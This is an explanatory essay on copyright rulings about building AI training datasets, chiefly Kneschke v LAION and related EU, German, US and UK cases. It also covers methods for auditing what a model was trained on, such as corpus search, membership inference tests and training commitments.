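The main European case on building an index is Kneschke v LAION. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, had put one of his pictures online through an agency's website, bigstockphoto.com (German text of the first judgment, published by Dalloz Actualité, 2024). In the second half of 2021, LAION's program downloaded the watermarked preview the agency showed to potential buyers. Software checked whether the picture matched its caption, and LAION added the link and caption to LAION-5B.

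Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to stop LAION from copying the photograph for training datasets. He didn't ask it to rule on the link itself or on any model that somebody later trained.

The court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It inspected the raw files on Kneschke's laptop and accepted that he had taken the picture. It also agreed that LAION had copied it without his consent. LAION argued that the download was a temporary technical copy, which German law exempts separately. The judges disagreed, because LAION had deliberately fetched the file to analyse it and hadn't told them how long it kept the copy.

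LAION won because of the research exception. The court held that checking a picture against its caption counts as text and data mining because it is a search for a correlation. Kneschke had objected that AI pictures would compete with photographers' work. The judges replied that compiling a dataset, training a model on it and generating pictures are three different steps, and that nobody compiling a dataset can foresee what a later model will produce. They reasoned that hardly any data mining would be legal if possible competition from a future model made the copying illegal.

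Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against him on 10 December 2025. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), says that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one. The lower court had left that question open but doubted that the general exception applied, because the agency's terms forbade automated downloading.

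The appeal judges didn't need to decide this point, since nobody can opt out of the research exception. The law firm Freshfields suggests in *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) that the judges decided it anyway to make the judgment harder to overturn. Their ruling on this point has made the case much more important for companies, which can't use the research exception and depend on the general one.

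### Why the photographer's opt-out failed

The agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. Under German law, an opt-out for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable.

Kneschke won most of the argument about these terms. The appeal court accepted that an agency can opt out on a photographer's behalf. The terms didn't mention text and data mining, but the court read their general ban on automated access as covering it, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. LAION also objected that the clause predated the German exception and so couldn't be an opt-out from it. The Regional Court had called this irrelevant because an owner doesn't need to have a particular statute in mind when opting out.

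The two courts disagreed about whether a ban written in ordinary English is machine-readable. The Regional Court was inclined to think it is. It saw a contradiction in letting companies use the exception to build programs that understand language without expecting them to use such programs to read opt-outs. It also suspected that LAION had suitable software in 2021, because LAION's program could already compare captions with pictures.

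The appeal court set a stricter test. Software must be able to interpret the text so that an automated process leaves the protected content alone, in Paul Keller's translation of the central passage (Open Future, *LAION Round 2*, 2025). The judges applied this test to the technology of late 2021, and Kneschke hadn't shown that programs could meet it then. According to heise online's *AI Training*, they added that a program able to match captions with images can't necessarily evaluate long terms of use.

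The appeal court seems right about the software. CLIP, which LAION used for the comparison, can process only a few dozen words at a time and can't determine what a contract forbids. The ban was also on a separate page of the agency's site, while LAION's program went straight to the image's address, so even a program that could interpret the terms would first have had to find them.

But because the test depends on the date of the copying, the ruling may not help anyone who downloads pictures now. Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download made in 2025, when language models could read terms of service. A company that follows LAION's links today makes its own copies, so it might have to respect a ban that LAION was free to ignore.

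Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about what form an opt-out must take, in cases that didn't involve AI training. Keller describes a 2024 Dutch ruling that automated systems must be able to detect and process the opt-out in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court held that a ban in a policy on a public web page could be enough.

A standard vocabulary for opt-outs would make them easier to obey. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been trying to agree on one. By December 2025, its draft defined only two terms, and neither had general support. By then, the internet company Cloudflare and a publishers' initiative called Really Simple Licensing had released separate systems, and the European Commission was consulting on which ones AI developers should have to recognise. A photographer who uses one system can't be sure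 that every crawler checks for it.

### Why commercial reuse didn't defeat the research exception

Kneschke pointed out that companies use LAION-5B to train commercial models. A non-profit could therefore copy pictures under a research exception and save companies some of the work of collecting them.

The Hamburg courts looked at what LAION itself had done. The Regional Court found that LAION's purpose in compiling the dataset was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. The appeal court regarded building the dataset as applied research because LAION had followed a methodical, verifiable process aimed at later discoveries. A company's later use of an open dataset doesn't change the purpose for which it was made.

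German law stops companies from using a research group as a front by denying the exception to any group that works with a company that has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke argued that a company had helped finance the dataset and that a LAION co-founder worked there. The Regional Court found this too vague to show control, and the appeal court also saw no decisive influence. Preferential access would have been hard to show because everyone could download the index on the same terms.

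The ruling also gives companies less than it might seem to, because LAION passed on only links. A company therefore needs its own legal basis for the copies it makes, normally the general exception, which lets rightsholders opt out. If LAION had handed over the files, it would have been much easier to argue that the research exception was being used to get around photographers' rights.

### The case in Germany's highest civil court

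The appeal court allowed a further appeal because no higher court had ruled on copyright and AI training. Preiss (2025), in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals to top German*, reported in December that Kneschke was taking the case to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe. According to the court's hearing announcement, reprinted as CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the question in case I ZR 281/25 is whether copying a photograph to create a training dataset infringes the photographer's copyright.

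At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the picture was copying, according to an AFP report in UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produced information about whether the two matched.

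Kneschke's argument is somewhat persuasive for a single comparison, but LAION ran the comparison on billions of pairs, and the German definition expressly includes the automated analysis of "one or more" works.

Koch also explained that his court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as about to do so, with questions about data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the news site Zeitgeistish, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German decision. If the judges refer the case, that decision will consist of questions for Luxembourg, and they will rule on Kneschke's claim only after getting the answers.

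### Keeping the copies

LAION says it deleted the pictures after analysing them, although Kneschke disputed this for his own photograph. Many collectors can't delete their copies so soon. Stieper, in *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI*, discusses researchers who want to train language models on the holdings of German libraries. They first have to gather the texts, prepare them and store them in a corpus.

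The law on keeping copies is fairly clear for research organisations. Article 3 lets them retain copies for research, expressly including the verification of results, so a university may keep its pictures after publishing a paper, provided it stores them securely. The directive's preamble lets member states make more detailed arrangements, such as appointing trusted bodies to hold the copies.

A company has a weaker position. Article 4 allows it to keep copies only as long as mining requires, and the German version requires it to delete them after that. The rule doesn't mention verification. It is unclear when the mining ends for a company that trains one model after another. The company could say it needs the pictures for the next version or to investigate a fault in the current one. A photographer could reply that this reasoning would let it keep them forever. The German rulings on LAION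 don't settle the question, because Kneschke sued only over the download.

A company that strictly obeys the deletion rule may destroy the files someone would need to audit its commercial models. It can still keep a list of links, download dates and content hashes, because a hash isn't a copy of the picture. An auditor who has the lighthouse photograph could use the list to check whether the same file was in the dataset, but not to count how many of the deleted pictures showed children.

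### Giving links or copies to others

Publishing links is much safer than publishing pictures. In Svensson (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that linking to a work doesn't infringe copyright if its owner has made it freely available online, because any internet user could already see it. Links to pictures posted without the owner's consent are riskier. Under GS Media (2016), someone who posts such a link for profit is presumed to know that the picture was posted unlawfully, while someone with no profit motive is generally liable only if they knew or should have known this.

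An index with billions of rows must contain many links to pictures that someone reposted without permission. LAION is a non-profit and can't check them all, and both facts probably help it legally. A company that sold access to a similar index would face more legal risk.

A curator who put the pictures themselves online would need the owners' permission, because both mining exceptions cover only copying. The law on sharing copies privately for research is less clear and varies by country. Germany's section 60d lets non-commercial researchers make copies available to a defined group of people for joint research, and to individual outsiders who check the quality of research. Access must end when the joint research or the check is finished.

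British law is stricter. Since 2014 it has allowed copying for non-commercial text and data analysis, but a researcher who passes such a copy to anyone else without the owner's permission infringes copyright.

### Training a model on the copies

The Hamburg rulings barely address training itself. LAION ran Kneschke's photograph through CLIP, an already trained model, to score how well the caption matched the image. The appeal court said it didn't matter to the case whether later training also counts as data mining.

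That question reached the EU Court of Justice in Like Company v Google. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google used articles from its news sites to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in chatbot answers in 2023 and 2024. A court in Budapest sent the EU court four questions, two of them about training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

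Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training because he considered them hypothetical. The court's press release on his opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), gives two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publisher had sued under a special right that protects press publications against "online use", which in his view doesn't include training.

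He gave his view on training anyway, for completeness. He concluded that training does involve copying protected works, but that the general mining exception usually permits it and the three-step test doesn't change this. One condition is lawful access, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains means that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which are large online collections of unlicensed books and articles.

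This favours companies that train on public web pages, but it isn't yet law. The judges often follow an advocate general's opinion but don't have to, and if they agree that the questions are hypothetical, they may say nothing about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar also warns that he sometimes expresses "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters and may refine it in future cases.

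Some academics had wanted the court to be cautious. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* calls the reference "factually murky". It warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which multinationals from outside Europe supply AI as a service, without resolving the questions of creators' consent and pay.

A court in Munich has taken a stricter view than Szpunar. GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and it gave them altered versions of the lyrics. When they used custom versions of the chatbot, web search was switched off. GEMA didn't have to prove that the works had been used, whereas Like Company did, because the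 court could treat it as established that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data.

LG München I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the court's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it if the text can be made perceptible again. This holds even if the text is spread over the model's weights and nobody can point to where it is stored. The court accepted that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training material, but held that it doesn't cover the copying involved in training, because that goes beyond preparing for data mining.

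OpenAI therefore has to stop copying the lyrics in its models and chatbot answers, tell GEMA how much it used them and what it earned, and pay damages. The order isn't final, and an appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e). Freshfields notes that critics accuse the judges of taking a shortcut to find OpenAI liable.

A higher court could reconcile much of this with Szpunar's view by allowing developers to copy works for training, but finding infringement where the finished model can reproduce a work. Such a ruling would make little difference to most photographs used to train image generators. The Munich judgment describes how a model may repeat a text that appeared on many websites, and the same probably holds for pictures. A model is unlikely to reproduce a photograph from one blog, but it might reproduce a product photograph that thousands of shops have reposted.

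If the Munich view prevails, anyone who publishes the weights of a model that has memorised a picture would be giving out a copy of that picture, even if they never released the dataset. In May 2026, the legal newsletter of the German research network, DFN (2026), said the new rulings had left the legality of training on protected works unclear.

### American and British rulings

The United States has no copyright exception specifically for data mining. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts the EU's specific rules with the general American defence of fair use, which two lower courts had by then applied to AI training. A judge decides whether copying is fair by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

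Both rulings came from federal judges in California in June 2025. In Bartz v Anthropic, the company had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it used them for a very different purpose. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. Anthropic then settled and agreed to destroy the pirated files, so no appeals court ruled on Alsup's reasoning.

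Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v Meta, in which thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had taken from shadow libraries. He also ruled for the company on training, but mainly because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training on protected works without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Unlike Alsup, he judged the downloads together with the training they were for. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books by using file-sharing software, which can upload parts of a file while downloading it.

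The judges agreed about the result for training but disagreed about how far training excuses the way a company got its copies. Under either approach, a collector who gives copies to others has to separately justify doing so.

In Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters, rejecting the fair use defence for Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points in court decisions. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, and its tool didn't generate new text. Bibas then allowed an immediate appeal to the Third Circuit on fair use and on whether the headnotes are original enough for copyright.

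None of the three cases concerns pictures from open web pages. An image that a photographer has put online for anyone to view isn't a pirated copy, but the collector hasn't bought it either. Stock agencies sell pictures for training, which gives them evidence of a market that the plaintiffs in Kadrey lacked.

In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI for using its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025. She held that the model wasn't a copy because its weights didn't store or reproduce the photographs. Getty received permission to appeal on this point. It won only a limited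 claim about its trade marks, which had appeared in some generated images.

A week later, the Munich court found that a model did contain copies. The two courts had different evidence, since GEMA could show chatbot answers that closely followed the lyrics. They also disagreed about what counts as a copy. For the Munich court, it was enough that the work could be recovered from the model's weights.

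### Can a university pass on its LAION images?

Suppose a German university followed LAION-5B's links in 2022, downloaded 100 million pictures and trained a model for a published paper. In 2026, a laboratory at another German university wants to repeat the work. About a quarter of the links no longer work, so the laboratory asks the first university for the original files.

The university probably made its copies lawfully. It is a research organisation, and the Regional Court in Hamburg treated a picture that anyone can view online as lawfully accessible. The research exception applies even when rightsholders have opted out. The remaining doubt is whether training counts as data mining. Szpunar's opinion would support the university on this point, but the Munich ruling would not. If the exception did apply, the university may keep the files for research or verification, as long as it stores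 them securely.

Rights holders would say that this doesn't entitle the university to hand over its copies. Article 3 allows a university to copy and keep works, but it also requires security, which would mean little if laboratories could pass the files on to one another. Each handover could lead to another, until researchers had built a parallel archive of the world's photographs. An owner who had taken a picture offline would never know who still had it. Rights holders might add that judges should read the research exception narrowly, because photographers can't opt out of it and receive no payment under it. The second laboratory could instead use the three-quarters of the links that still work.

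The researchers' best answer is that the law allows them to keep copies for verification, and that a check by the people who made the original mistake isn't worth much. Section 60d lets outsiders see the material for this purpose. The researchers could also argue that giving files to one named laboratory isn't making them available to the public, because under EU case law "the public" means a fairly large and indefinite number of people. The handover would hardly harm sales, since the second laboratory could lawfully have downloaded the same pictures in 2022. If that laboratory instead downloaded only the pictures still online, nobody could tell whether a changed result came from the method or from the missing pictures.

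The researchers have a stronger case for access than for a complete second copy. German law covers individual outsiders who check the quality of research, and it is uncertain whether that includes a whole laboratory training a new model. Permission to view files may not include permission to copy 100 million of them. The second laboratory could invoke the research exception for its own copies, but only if it had lawful access to the files, which depends on whether the first university was allowed to provide that access.

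The safest course is for the first university to keep the files and let the second laboratory run its training program on the university's computers. Nobody outside then receives a copy, and the university can end access when the replication is over. If that is impractical, the two could sign an agreement that limits use of the files to the replication, names the people with access and requires deletion afterwards. This would make handing over the files easier to defend, but it couldn't make the copying legal if copyright law doesn't allow it.

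Copyright exceptions don't permit anyone to pass on abuse images, and they don't override data protection law. The university should therefore remove everything that LAION has deleted from its index before either step.

The answer changes if the laboratory is part of a company, because a judge might see the handover as a way to give the company pictures whose owners had opted out. It also depends on the country. The directive's preamble leaves peer review and joint research to an older exception for scientific research that member states don't have to adopt, so a university elsewhere in the EU may have no equivalent of the German rule. A British university that had copied the pictures under the UK exception would need permission from the owner of every protected picture it handed over.

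## Finding out what a model was trained on

If the second laboratory runs its program on the first university's computers, both groups know which pictures the new model learned from. Outsiders rarely know this. The photographer who took the lighthouse picture may be able to download a model's weights, or may have only a website that returns images on request. How much outsiders can find out depends on what they ask and what the builder lets them see.

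### What an audit can ask

To audit training data is to check what went into a model without having to take the builder's word for it. Auditors may ask about membership (whether a particular item was in the data), composition (what the data is like as a whole, such as how much of it is duplicated), or cause (whether a particular item led the model to behave in a certain way).

These questions need different evidence. Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés in CommonPool from 0.1% of the pool, but a sample that small would almost certainly miss the lighthouse picture. Finding the picture wouldn't show that it influenced a model's output either. An image generator that draws a lighthouse with the same crooked railing may have learned the railing from somebody else's picture of the same building.

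### Searching an open corpus

When a builder has published its data, an auditor can search it. Reading billions of documents for every query would be far too slow, so search programs prepare an index first. For each word, an inverted index lists the documents that contain it, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. To find captions with both "lighthouse" and "Maine", the program keeps the documents that are on both words' lists.

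*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) combined this kind of search with a counting program to examine ten collections, including the English captions and links of LAION-5B. To find duplicates without holding every text in memory, the program computes a hash of each text and counts the hashes that occur more than once.

In LAION's English data, 54% of the captions were duplicates. Those 1.25 billion rows had only 342 million different captions, and the most common, "Front Cover", appeared about a million times. Links repeated less often, with 158.8 million rows (7%) sharing a link with at least one other row. The most frequent entry in the link column was the word UNLIKELY, which appeared 33,142 times. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to a parsing error. LAION used the same word to label pictures that are probably not explicit, so the label may have ended up in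 the link column. The next most frequent entry appeared 27,162 times and linked to a plain white image on a website for computer drivers.

If LAION deletes one row on request, other rows may still lead to the same picture. The count of links also misses copies at other addresses, such as the one on Pinterest, which matters to anyone using the index as evidence. A model trained on a picture many times is more likely to retain detectable traces of it.

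Searching training data also helps to check whether a model was trained on the tests used to evaluate it. Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 sets of test questions in four text corpora. For 15 of the sets, at least one corpus contained 5% or more of the questions. RedPajama, one of the four corpora, contained all of COPA, a reasoning test.

Automatic counts still need checking by hand. The search pattern for phone numbers worked well on some of the text corpora, but only 7% of its hits in LAION's captions were real phone numbers.

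A text search of LAION covers the captions but not the content of the pictures. To search the content, an auditor has to compare images, and copies are then harder to tell from pictures that are merely similar. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) used CLIP embeddings to find copies in LAION's data. When they inspected pairs of pictures whose embeddings were a moderate distance apart, about 8% were duplicates and the rest only looked alike. To be safe, they discarded every candidate within that distance, about three-quarters of the total.

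Even a perfect search shows only what is in the collection searched, which may not be the data a model was trained on. RedPajama, for example, imitates the data behind Meta's LLaMA models, but Meta didn't train them on it.

### Tracing an answer back to the data

A related tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), takes text a model has written and searches for the same words in the model's training data. It was built for OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

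The tool relies on a suffix array, which is an alphabetical list of all the suffixes in a corpus. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, so "the red lighthouse" has the suffixes "the red lighthouse", "red lighthouse" and "lighthouse". Sorting the suffixes puts every occurrence of a phrase in one block of the list. A program can find that block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

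For each position in the model's answer, OLMoTrace looks up the text from there onwards in a sorted index of the corpus. If the corpus doesn't contain all of that text, the longest partial match is next to where the full text would have been in the index. The tool keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

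A match proves that the words were in the data. In one example, OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents with the same words. That doesn't show that OLMo learned the fact from any of those documents, since it may have learned it from hundreds of others that phrase it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as support for it.

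Failing to find a match doesn't prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so on passages longer than about 15 tokens OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many documents share, and it no longer ranked the true source first.

To establish cause, an auditor would ideally retrain the model without the document and see whether the behaviour disappears. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining by calculating how each training example changed the weights, but Liu and colleagues think they need too much computation for trillions of tokens. Researchers have tested such methods on smaller problems. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that fine-tunes a language model on a set of abstracts and selects the facts that the model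 gets right only afterwards. An attribution method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. This is a reasonable test because the model must have learned those facts during fine-tuning. Auditors can't make the same before-and-after comparison for a fact that a model learned somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens.

### Testing the finished model

Most builders don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic problem as using access to a model to determine whether a given record was in its training data. They call this an attack because the answer can expose private information, such as whether someone was a patient at a certain hospital. A photographer or an auditor can use the same test to gather evidence about what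 a model was trained on.

Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so an unusually low error on an item suggests that the model was trained on it. With a language model, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each token of a document. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, so the tester adds noise to a picture and measures how well the model identifies that noise. In either case, the tester flags items whose error is below some cut-off.

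Researchers judge the test by its true positive rate, the share of training items it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of other items it flags by mistake. A stricter cut-off lowers both. They also report the AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training item above a random outside item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model will have low error on a common phrase or a plain white picture whether or not it trained on them, because both are easy to predict. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's error with that of reference models that didn't train on the item. If the reference models also have low error, the model's low error is little evidence that it trained on the item.

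### Old members and new non-members

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need some items that were in the training data and some that weren't. Many have used articles from before a language model's cut-off date as members and newer articles as non-members. A test may then seem to detect training data when it is really detecting an article's age from the names and events mentioned in the text.

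*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows how to expose flawed tests of membership inference. A program that never consults the model should do no better than chance at telling which items were in the model's training data. If it does better, the training items differ from the other items in some way besides membership, such as their dates. Even small variations in how researchers collected the two groups can let the program beat chance.

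Tests of image generators have the same weakness. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) reports a test on Stable Diffusion that used LAION pictures as members and pictures from COCO, a separate research dataset, as non-members. The LAION pictures came from a subset selected for attractiveness, while COCO consists mostly of everyday scenes. Part of the test's success could come from detecting this difference rather than membership.

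Dubiński and colleagues built a fairer comparison called LAION-mi. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on pairs from LAION-5B with English captions, so they took non-members from the pairs with captions in other languages, which LAION had machine-translated into English. A simple classifier could still tell the two groups of captions apart with 90% accuracy without using Stable Diffusion. They therefore repeatedly trained classifiers and kept only the members that the classifiers mistook for non-members, until the groups were almost indistinguishable.

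On this benchmark, their best test identified 2.5% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same generator on 633 Pokémon pictures, where one test identified 99.5%. A model trained repeatedly on a few hundred pictures memorises them, so a photographer can learn very little from that result about a model trained on two billion.

Nobody can be sure that LAION-mi's members were in the training data, because links can die or change. Dubiński and colleagues found that about 10% of the links were dead. They considered it unlikely that a link had been dead during training and worked again later, but couldn't rule it out.

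This probably doesn't change their conclusion. If one in ten supposed members had been missing from training, and the test flagged those at the false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate for real members would be about 2.7% instead of 2.5%. But nobody can check the test result for an individual picture unless Stability AI has kept a record of its downloads.

### What the best tests achieve

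Membership tests have improved since then. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the images a generator returns. A language model rewords a picture's caption several times, the generator produces images for each version, and the researchers measure how closely the best results match the original picture. If the generator trained on the picture, slightly different wordings should still produce close matches.

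On LAION-mi, this method had an AUC of about 0.66 for three versions of Stable Diffusion. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 13.7% to 16.7% of the members, though this was clearly better than chance and better than the seven methods it was compared with.

Qi and colleagues also tested newer generators, including DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, by comparing LAION pictures with Flickr pictures released from 2025 onwards. They matched the two sets carefully, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. But they had to assume that the models were trained on the LAION pictures, because OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed their training data. A good score on this benchmark therefore can't show that a method detects which pictures those models were trained on.

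To find out whether better tests would help with language models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the tested model had gone through its data once, as is common in large training runs. When they trained a small model twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Most outsiders can't afford this approach. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that training Stable Diffusion once costs $600,000, and at that price 128 reference models would cost about $77 million.

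The most controlled experiment so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They inserted into the training data one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty. They then had a closer comparison than any real auditor would have, because the official release of the model was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

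Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, compared with its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But its size varied so much between documents that the basic test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a false positive rate of 1%. An improved score that allowed for the noise in each document identified 8.8%. Tests without a reference model did barely better than guessing.

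The test detects scientific papers much more often when they are repeated in the training data. It caught about 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that a widely reposted picture would be much easier to detect than one that appeared only once.

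Short, formulaic texts were also easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each source, the basic test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of the scientific papers. 89% of the average effect remained after further training turned the model into a chatbot.

### One flagged picture among many

Suppose a test catches 5% of training items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If a photographer runs the test on a picture and it is flagged, how likely is it that the model trained on that picture?

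When a test flags a picture as training data, the chance that the flag is right depends on how common training pictures are among those tested. Suppose someone tests 2,000 pictures, half of which were in the training data. The test correctly flags 50 of the 1,000 training pictures and wrongly flags 10 of the others, so 50 of 60 flags are right, or 83%. Now suppose they test 100,000 pictures, of which only 100 were in the training data. At the same rates, the test flags 5 of those 100 and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only 5 of 1,004 flags are right, or about 0.5%.

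Banaei and colleagues also calculated what share of their basic test's flags would be correct. If half of the candidates were members, meaning they were in the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of the candidates were members, and to 0.8% if 0.2% were.

Other evidence can make a flag more convincing. If a public index lists the photograph and the builder has named that index as a source, the chance that the photograph was in the training data is much higher than one in a thousand even before the test. The test result adds to this evidence, but the index is the stronger part of it.

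In court, a photographer would also have to show how often the test is wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is impossible for ordinary items, because nobody outside the company knows which items were left out of the training data, and training a large model again without the disputed item costs too much. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. An accused company could demonstrate this to a judge with other pictures of the same lighthouse taken from the same spot.

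Zhang and colleagues propose better kinds of evidence, including canaries, which are items planted in advance. For example, a photographer could generate 1,000 random codes, pick one at random, publish it in the captions of their pictures and keep the other 999 secret. A model that wasn't trained on those captions would have only a one in a thousand chance of assigning the published code the highest probability. This solves the problem of the unknown error rate, but only for material marked before the builder collected it. A second option is to get the model to reproduce a work almost exactly, as GEMA did with its song lyrics. This is strong evidence, but most pictures influence a model too little for it to reproduce them.

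### Testing a whole collection

Someone with many items can combine weak signals from each, a method called dataset inference. As *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes it, the tester takes a set of suspect items and a comparison set of similar items that the model certainly didn't train on. They compute a membership score for every item and use a statistical test to see whether the suspect items score higher on average than the comparison items, by more than chance would explain. A version for diffusion models called CDI combines several measurements into each score, using one part of the data to learn the best combination and another part for the test.

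Testing sets of items works far better than testing individual items. With sets of 30 images, the method of Qi and colleagues reached an AUC above 0.95. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. With a weaker reference model, an earlier checkpoint that anyone can download, it took 87 pairs.

The comparison set must be suitable, and a larger collection doesn't fix a bad one. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that were not in the model's training data with StackExchange posts. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers. The documents inserted into the training data were mostly scientific papers, and training on them had made other papers more probable too. This raised the probability of papers outside the training data by about 4% per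 token, almost twice the extra increase from training on a paper itself.

A photographer might use published pictures as the suspect set and unpublished ones from the same trips for comparison. But photographers usually publish their best pictures, so the two sets would differ in quality. Choosing at random which pictures to publish would avoid this, but few working photographers would do that.

The side effect also makes it harder to tell what caused a model's output. If related documents change how a model treats a text it has never seen, a model may imitate a photographer's style partly because it learned from similar photographers, so removing all of that photographer's pictures from the training data wouldn't necessarily remove the resemblance.

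### Proof from the builder

The simplest evidence a builder could offer for its account of the training data is a commitment. Before training, the builder hashes every file, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one short hash remains, which it publishes with a date. Changing any file later would change that final hash. To prove that one picture is on a list of 5.8 billion, the builder needs to reveal only about 33 other hashes, roughly one kilobyte. The method takes little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the model. But a commitment proves only that the builder had certain files at a certain time, not that it trained on them.

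A training transcript connects the files to the model. The builder saves the order of the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A verifier reruns some stretches of training between checkpoints and compares the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), develops this idea and tests it on models including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It also describes a check that takes less computation. A model is briefly better at predicting examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint is better at predicting the data the builder claims to have just used.

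The OLMo experiment shows that outsiders can repeat part of a larger training run if the developer releases enough. Banaei and colleagues started from a published checkpoint, reconstructed the data order and ran all 23,852 steps of a later training stage. They were studying membership in the training data and had deliberately changed some documents, so they didn't verify the original model. They also covered only about 1% of its training, because the earlier stage of 4 trillion tokens was beyond their budget.

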